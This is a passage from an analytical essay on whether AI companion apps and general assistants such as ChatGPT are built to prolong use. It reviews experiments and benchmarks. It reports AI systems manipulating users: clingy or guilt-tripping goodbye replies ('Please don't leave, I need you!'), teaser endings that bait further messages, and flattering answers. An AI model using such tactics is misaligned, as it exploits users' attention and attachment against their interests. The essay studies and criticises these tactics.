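The average was 37% across the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The three apps with ads averaged 43%, and the two that charged users but had no ads averaged 29%. This fits the weaker-incentive claim, but six apps are too few to test it. Chai, which had ads, also had the lowest rate of any app that sold premium features. The rates for Replika and Character.ai show that these replies can be common without advertising.

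They don't show that anyone designed the replies to keep people chatting. A model playing a jealous boyfriend may produce a clingy goodbye because it learned from human stories with such scenes. Still, a company that tracks how long people stay would have little reason to remove the clingy goodbyes.

Companion apps can also charge for intimacy directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how Replika began charging users to exchange erotic messages, after which distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. A subscriber who feels that way is unlikely to cancel, whether or not the companion is good for her.

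De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered each goodbye with one of six replies, assigned at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange in an imagined app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit, 0 to 100 |
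|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages. People told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity, while others wrote back in irritation or to be polite. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave. This is fairly direct evidence of use that people would rather have avoided, although even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half.

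In a third experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship.

The last column matters most for a subscription company, because it depends on renewals. Clinging and threats made people more inclined to quit, so such a company has reason to avoid them. But the reply that increased use the most didn't measurably increase the intention to quit. The need for renewals might therefore discourage crude manipulation but not the subtler kind. People reported these intentions after reading one exchange in an imaginary app, and someone who met the same trick every evening might react differently.

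### Whether general assistants prolong conversations

In early 2026, ChatGPT ended some answers with teasers similar to the "one more thing" reply, such as an offer to reveal three things the user would want to know. In mid-March, OpenAI released an update to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound. OpenAI had announced ads for ChatGPT two months earlier, so advertising could have been a motive here, unlike in the GPT-4o episode.

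The teasers may have come from ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports that eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested without a system prompt, produced no engagement bait in a total of 864 answers. GPT-5 models also produced none in 450 answers to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. The teasers seem to have appeared in several ChatGPT models at once, and for the yard question they disappeared between March 16 and 17.

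This makes it less likely that the models were trained to tease users regardless of instructions. But training could still have made them prone to teasing when a system prompt encouraged a certain style. The test was also small for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 had no cases in 33 answers, but its true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Many answers offered further help, which can be useful but also invites another message. GPT-5.4 mini made such an offer in 71% of its answers, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

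*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition. It tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies for nine kinds of behavior that could encourage unhealthy attachment or overuse. One was "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for.

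Claude Opus 4.6 failed that check about 36% of the time, though it had produced no engagement bait in the other test. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led other models to misbehave, mostly in casual or personal conversation, and counted milder behavior, such as more warmth than the request called for. Their figures are useful for comparing models but don't show how often hooks appear in everyday use.

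Across all nine checks, xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest failure rate, 13.8%, and it also did best on engagement hooks. Grok 3, from 19 months earlier, had the highest failure rate, 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of checks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, even though ChatGPT carries ads and Claude doesn't. These totals include checks such as whether a model admits to being an AI, so they don't rank the companies on engagement alone. But they give no sign that the company without ads has the better-behaved model.

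The hooks check is also less reliable than most of the others. Slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested the models without system prompts, so they couldn't detect anything a company adds in its own app.

### Changes that could reduce use

OpenAI has also made changes that could reduce how much people use ChatGPT. Since August 2025, it has used a pop-up to ask users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. OpenAI says these reminders help keep time spent "intentional and balanced". The version it published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

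Like Netflix's "Are you still watching?", OpenAI's break reminder may also suit the company, since long sessions on a flat fee use more computing power without bringing in more revenue. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on whether people stop when they see the reminder. In Nevskaya and Albuquerque's simulation of World of Warcraft, break notices increased habitual play, so a reminder can't count as protection until someone measures what users do after seeing it.

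Making ChatGPT less flattering carried a clearer risk. Some users felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* took as a sign that people can form strong attachments to a chatbot without being delusional. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, despite further protests. By then only 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026). Losing some of them would have barely changed OpenAI's figures for returning users, so the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would weigh a larger loss.

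Removing the teasers is better evidence of restraint, because it affected far more people and OpenAI did it within days of widespread complaints. The GPT-4o rollback is also better evidence. But both times, users had noticed the problem and were complaining publicly. OpenAI would not face that pressure over a feature that increased use without annoying anyone.

### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI says it cares most about whether people accomplish what they came to do, but its public statements don't explain how it measures this. A person who stops replying may have solved her problem or given up. Return visits are much easier to count, so they could influence decisions more than OpenAI intends.

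Outsiders also can't see the full set of reward signals. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists several, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. It doesn't mention rewarding a model when a user sends another message or returns the next day, but the list isn't complete. Anthropic's case against ads includes no comparable list for Claude.

System prompts are another gap. A company can change them quickly without retraining the model, and could use different ones for different users. If it told its assistant to be warmer with subscribers who seemed likely to cancel, a researcher testing the underlying model wouldn't find out.

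Results for paying users would be especially useful. OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4o test doesn't separate subscribers from free users, so it doesn't show whether flattery made people more likely to renew. Records of tests in which different measures favored different versions of an assistant would be the most revealing. If one version brought 2% more people back each day and another solved more of their problems in fewer messages, the company's choice between them would be better evidence of its priorities than either company's published principles are.
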